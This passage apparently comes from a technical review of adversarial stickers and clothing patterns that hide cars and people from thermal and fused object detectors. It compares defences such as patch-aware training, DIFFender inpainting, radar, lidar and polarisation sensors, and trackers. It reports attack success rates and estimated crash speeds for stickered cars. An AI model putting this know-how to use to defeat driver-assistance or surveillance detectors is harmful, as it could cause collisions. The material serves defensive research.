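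A pattern that fools a fused detector may not fool separate visible and thermal detectors. In simulation, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues computed clothing patterns on an early-, a mid- and a late-fusion detector, then tried them on the separate YOLOv11 pair. None succeeded in more than 1 percent of cases. Patterns computed on the separate pair hid 38 to 86 percent of people from the three fused detectors.

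A likely reason is that a pattern can fool a fused detector by disrupting how it combines the images, while leaving enough evidence in each image for a detector that uses only that image. The researchers therefore optimised one pattern against all four arrangements together. It hid people from those detectors in at least 96 percent of simulated cases, and from four other detectors not used in the optimisation in 76 to 99 percent.

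For vehicles, the physical evidence is still limited to separate detectors. Wei and colleagues used one detector for each camera, as did Hu and Shi, and the description of the drone tests of the coloured boards doesn't mention any fusion. The closest equivalent to the clothing experiment would be recording a car covered in printed colours and aluminium film with both cameras and testing it on a fused detector, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

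## What protects a thermal detector against such stickers?

The operator of a thermal camera can retrain the detector, repair the image before the detector processes it, or add a different kind of sensor. General-purpose defences did little against the stickers designed for the Mercedes. Defences designed to counter patches did much better, but researchers tested them on people rather than vehicles.

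### Five general-purpose defences

Zhu and colleagues tried five defences in simulation. Without a defence, the computed stickers hid the car in 96.31 percent of cases. The best defence lowered this only to 88.83 percent, and the worst to 94.81 percent.

All five defenses come from research on digital attacks that slightly change many pixels of an image file. One is adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. Zhu and colleagues cite its 2015 version, which makes those images by adding faint noise across the whole picture. If they used it unchanged, they did not train the detector on images with stickers.

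The other four alter the pixels, which can destroy faint noise but has little effect on a large flat shape:

- Pixel masking blanks out some of the pixels. A few missing dots barely change the outline of a sticker that covers hundreds of pixels.
- Bit squeezing reduces the number of grey levels. With 3 bits, eight levels remain. A film at 0.2 moves to 0.14 and a car at 0.8 moves to 0.86, so the contrast between them actually rises from 0.60 to 0.71.
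- JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores the fine detail in each block less precisely. A block inside a sticker is a single flat grey, which JPEG preserves almost exactly.
- Total variation minimisation smooths the image by reducing the differences between neighbouring pixels.

In a common form, total variation minimisation looks for the image z that makes this sum as small as possible:

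½ Σ (z − x)² + λ Σ |∇z|

Here x is the original image, |∇z| is the local difference in brightness, and λ sets the strength of the smoothing. Suppose x contains a round patch with a radius of r pixels. Lowering its contrast by δ reduces the second term by 2πrλδ, because the patch has that much edge, but adds ½πr²δ² to the first. The best compromise is

δ = 2λ / r

With λ = 0.1, a dot with a radius of 1 pixel loses 0.2 of its contrast, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A sticker with a radius of 24 pixels, about the size of a half-metre sticker at 8 metres, loses only 0.008.

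Wei, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model*, tested the same four image defences on thermal pictures of pedestrians. They compared them with their own method, DIFFender, which finds a patch and paints over it. These are the shares of people that Faster R-CNN missed:

| Defence | No patch | Aerogel patch (2023) | Spline patch |
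|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 86.7% | 78.1% |
| Pixel masking | 0.0% | 85.2% | 78.1% |
| Bit squeezing | 0.8% | 82.8% | 71.9% |
| JPEG compression | 2.3% | 85.9% | 74.2% |
| Total variation minimisation | 6.3% | 47.7% | 47.7% |
| DIFFender | 5.5% | 17.2% | 19.5% |

Total variation minimisation did much better here than any of the five defences on the car. The size of the patches may explain part of this. They covered about 150 pixels, the area of a circle with a 7-pixel radius, so by the formula they would lose over three times as much contrast as the half-metre sticker. The smoothing also made the detector miss 6 percent of the people without patches.

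Zhu and colleagues applied their defences only to digital images of the car. Running the four image defences on the frames already recorded in the car parks would show whether sensor noise and blurred edges change the result.

### Training on patches instead of noise

Adversarial training works much better when the training images contain the kind of patch the attacker uses. Hu and colleagues retrained YOLOv3 on a mixture of clean images and images with their curved-block patches, and the success rate of their patch fell from 86 to 28 percent. They then computed a new patch against the retrained detector, which succeeded 37 percent of the time.

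The 37 percent figure is more realistic because an attacker may know about the defence and adapt to it. It is still less than half the original rate. Hu and colleagues also tried a defence that locates suspicious areas and fills them in, but the patch still succeeded 66 percent of the time.

Computing attacks during training takes a lot of time. Strack, Waseda and colleagues (2023) describe a faster method, POD, in *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection*. POD pastes squares of random size, angle and position into the training images instead of computing attacks. Some squares are black, some invert the grey values beneath them, and some contain random noise. The detector learns to find the people and to draw boxes labelled "patch" around the squares.

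They trained YOLOv5 in this way and measured its average precision for people:

| Test images | Ordinary training | POD |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Random noise patch | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Warming and cooling pastes | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Aerogel patch (2023), different images | 0.50 | 0.91 |

POD took no longer than ordinary training, while a version that computed new attacks during training took five times as long. Learning to label the patches also raised average precision against the pastes from 0.66 to 0.76.

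Strack and colleagues conclude that infrared patches are less effective than researchers had believed. Their evidence supports this for the patches they tested, but they added every patch digitally, and most of the tests used only 84 images with 154 people.

It's unclear whether POD would work as well for cars. Random patches lowered the ordinary person detector's average precision from 0.92 to 0.64, and POD corrected much of that general weakness. The car detector hardly had this weakness, since it missed only 6 percent of the real cars with randomly shaped stickers, so training it on random squares might not help much. Still, POD's success against the computed aerogel shapes is a reason for optimism, and a test on cars would take little effort.

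A car detector with a "patch" label might also give more false alarms, because windows and panels that reflect the sky can look like flat dark patches. But the label could still help a guard, since a patch in the middle of a car park would be worth checking even if the detector found no car around it.

### Teaching a detector about heat

Zhao and colleagues add physical knowledge to adversarial training by using the fairly stable order of brightness among cars, people and other objects in thermal images. Their method is called knowledge-guided adversarial training.

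For each training picture, the program ranks the background and the classes of object by their average grey value. It then makes a second ranking from the boxes the detector predicts. If a box for a car mostly contains road, for example, its average may put the car in the wrong place. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (K(K² − 1))

K is the number of items ranked, and d is the difference between an item's places in the two rankings. Identical rankings give ρ = 1, and reversed ones give −1. With three items, swapping two neighbours gives 0.5.

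A ranking changes in jumps, so it doesn't provide a usable gradient. The program instead uses ρ to decide how much each picture counts during training:

w = 1 − ln(0.5ρ + 1)

The weight w is about 0.6 when the rankings agree and 1.7 when they are reversed, so the detector learns more from pictures in which it gets the thermal order wrong. A second weight is higher for pictures whose classes keep the same order in most of the dataset, but it varies by only about 12 percent.

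Zhao and colleagues combined this with several existing methods of robust training, including one called SALC. The table gives the mean average precision of Faster R-CNN on the FLIR street images, in percent:

| Test | Ordinary training | SALC | SALC with thermal knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 64.2 | 59.4 | 62.3 |
| Attack on the labels | 12.4 | 52.0 | 56.2 |
| Attack on the box positions | 11.3 | 52.7 | 59.7 |
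| Attack alternating between the two | 10.2 | 51.2 | 55.4 |
| Blur | 42.1 | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Random noise | 39.9 | 48.3 | 52.3 |

SALC provides most of the protection against the attacks, and the thermal knowledge adds another 4 to 7 points. The abstract's claim of better accuracy on clean images is true in comparison with SALC, but not with ordinary training, relative to which Faster R-CNN lost about 2 points and YOLOv8 lost 5. The thermal knowledge slowed training by about 4 percent but doesn't slow the finished detector.

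The three attacks in the table are digital and change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 grey levels. Aluminium film can change the grey value far more, by 89 levels in the earlier example of automatic contrast. Zhao and colleagues tested one design for physical patches, the 2023 aerogel patch, on pedestrian images with YOLOv8. The patch still succeeded in 65.6 percent of cases, only 5.8 points less than with SALC alone. The method therefore defends well against faint noise, but there is little evidence that it would stop a sticker.

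The physical knowledge also affects only the training, so the finished detector doesn't check whether the objects in a new picture have a plausible thermal order. Such a check might not catch a sticker. If film covers 15 percent of the visible car and is 89 levels darker than the paint, the car's average grey value falls by only about 13 levels, which may often be too little to change its place in that order.

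### Finding the patch and painting over it

DIFFender uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to produce natural-looking images by removing noise. Wei and colleagues found that simply adding noise to the attacked picture and letting the model clean it fails, because enough noise to remove the patch also changes the rest of the scene.

They noticed, however, that when the model reconstructs the same picture several times, the results differ most where the patch is. DIFFender therefore adds a moderate amount of noise and makes two reconstructions, one guided by a text prompt and one without it. It marks a pixel as part of a patch if

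(1/3) Σ |x_a − x_b| > θ

where x_a and x_b are the two reconstructions, the sum covers three repetitions, and θ is a threshold. The program smooths and slightly enlarges the marked area, and the diffusion model then fills it with something that fits the surroundings.

The method needed substantial changes for thermal images. The version for ordinary photographs caused YOLOv3 to miss 42 percent of people who had no patch. Adding a prompt for infrared images and two terms to the training loss reduced this to 7 percent.

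In a physical test, DIFFender reduced the spline patch's success rate from 77 to 20 percent when the camera faced the target head-on, and from 54 to 29 percent at angles of up to 30 degrees to the side. This is the best physical evidence for a defence against infrared patches, but the targets were again people.

An image of a car with five stickers could be harder to repair. On ordinary photographs, an image classifier protected by DIFFender was 88 percent accurate when patches covered 5 percent of the picture, but only 57 percent accurate when they covered 15 percent. A nearby car can fill much of the picture, so its stickers might cover 15 percent of it. The diffusion model might also mistake a flat dark sticker for a window and leave it in place.

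Wei and colleagues tested adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, on ordinary photographs, but their infrared tests used two existing patch methods designed without DIFFender in mind. The direct test for cars would be to compute new stickers against a Faster R-CNN protected by DIFFender or trained on patches, then film them on a real car.

### What would other sensors record?

A sensor that doesn't measure thermal radiation could find the car even if the thermal detector fails completely. Zhu and colleagues tested the film only on thermal detectors, so the estimates below for other sensors are based on physics.

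The simplest protection is to add a visible-light camera. In daylight, its detector would probably find the car despite the film, unless the attacker had also added a printed pattern. The camera helps much less in the dark.

The stickers should have almost no effect on radar. Car radars commonly work at about 77 gigahertz, a wavelength of 4 millimetres. At that frequency, radio waves penetrate only about 0.3 micrometres into aluminium, so the 80-micrometre film reflects them. The metal panel underneath already does the same, so the stickers barely change the echo. Radar is less reliable for stationary cars, because their echoes can resemble those from a bridge or a metal sign, and many systems treat stationary echoes with caution.

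Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, often at a near-infrared wavelength of about 0.9 micrometres. The film's thickness is negligible compared with the usual error of a few centimetres. Its shininess matters more, because a beam that hits the film at an angle may reflect away from the sensor. The stickers could therefore leave holes in the lidar's 3D picture of the car, as windows do, but the lidar would still detect the rest of the body.

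Wang and colleagues consider radar and lidar of limited use against camouflage because radar gives only coarse reflections from an object, lidar gives its shape and distance, and neither reveals much about its material. This objection is reasonable for a drone looking for vehicles under nets, but it applies less to a braking system, which only has to detect that something solid is in the way.

Polarisation could reveal the film itself. Light waves vibrate in different directions, and reflection can favour one of them. A polarisation camera measures how strongly:

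P = (I_max − I_min) / (I_max + I_min)

I_max and I_min are the highest and lowest brightness the camera would measure as a polarising filter rotates in front of it. For a lacquer with a refractive index of 1.5, the mirror-like reflection is completely polarised (P = 1) at 56 degrees. Aluminium reflects both directions of vibration strongly, so its P is only about 0.05 at that angle. The film would probably appear as a weakly polarised patch on a more strongly polarised car. The difference should be clearest on black paint, because white paint scatters a lot of unpolarised light, which lowers P. Light from a blue sky is already polarised, which would complicate the measurement.

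Wang and colleagues note that polarisation signals are often stronger on surfaces with mirror-like reflections and weaker on camouflage nets. Their drone runs a separate detector for each of its polarisation, multispectral and thermal cameras. The system matches overlapping boxes from two of the detectors and uses the third as a further check. It reached a mean average precision of 82.7 percent on camouflaged vehicles and took 16 milliseconds per result. But this doesn't show how well it would handle computed stickers, which exploit a weakness in the network rather than making a vehicle blend in as nets and coatings do.

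The benefit of a second sensor also depends on how the system combines the results. Suppose the thermal detector finds the stickered car in 8.5 percent of frames and a radar independently finds it 95 percent of the time. A system that accepts either result finds the car 95.4 percent of the time. A system that requires both finds it only 8.1 percent of the time, less often than the thermal camera alone. Designers may still require both because this prevents unnecessary emergency braking.

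### A missed frame is not a missed car

The stickers' success rates are measured on single frames, but a driver-assistance system usually follows objects over time. Its tracker links boxes from successive frames, estimates each object's speed and predicts where it will appear next. If the detector misses the car for a few frames, the tracker can rely on its predictions until the next detection.

Trackers commonly wait for several detections before they treat an object as real. Suppose a tracker requires at least three detections in five frames. If p is the chance that the detector finds the car in one frame, and the frames are independent, the chance of confirming the car is

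10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

At 30 frames per second, the tracker gets six separate groups of five frames each second. The table shows how the success rate per frame affects the result:

| Attack success rate per frame | Car confirmed within five frames | Car confirmed within a second |
|---|---|---|
| 91.5% (real cars, Faster R-CNN) | 0.5% | 3% |
| 73% (lowest simulated transfer rate) | 13% | 55% |
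| 37% (re-optimised patch on people, after adversarial training) | 73% | over 99.9% |

A defence can therefore help without stopping the attack in every frame. Lowering the attack's success rate from 91.5 to 73 percent raises the chance of confirming the car within a second from 3 to 55 percent. The best of the five general-purpose defences lowers the success rate only to 88.8 percent, which would raise that chance to about 7 percent.

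Neighbouring frames are similar, so misses and detections in real video come in groups. Grouped detections make it easier for a tracker to collect three close together. Zhu and colleagues could replace these illustrations with a real result by running a tracker on their 30 videos.

A tracker can also help if the detector finds the car from far away, where the stickers are too small to have much effect, because it then has the car's position before they start to work. Suppose the tracker drops an object after 30 missed frames in a row. If the detector misses the car in 91.5 percent of frames and the frames are independent, the chance that any particular run of 30 frames contains no detection is 0.915³⁰, or 7 percent. Long runs of misses are more likely in real video, where frames are not independent, but an established track is still harder to defeat than a single frame. This protection is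 lost if the stickers work from the moment the car comes into view, because the tracker has no earlier detections to build a track from.

The braking system then has to decide whether the tracked object is close enough and approaching fast enough to require braking. A delay in this chain can cause a crash even if the system eventually finds the car. At 50 mph (80 km/h), a car travels 22 metres in a second and needs 38 metres to brake to a stop. If the system should have started braking at 38 metres but confirms the stationary car one second later, only 16 metres remain. The impact speed is then

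80 × √(1 − 16/38) ≈ 61 km/h

Even the driving tests of the heat-lamp attack by Bhupathiraju and colleagues counted missed detections of pedestrians, which are not the same as failures to brake. A system-level test of the car stickers would have to record whether a vehicle with a thermal camera, a tracker and its other sensors stops in time behind a stickered car.
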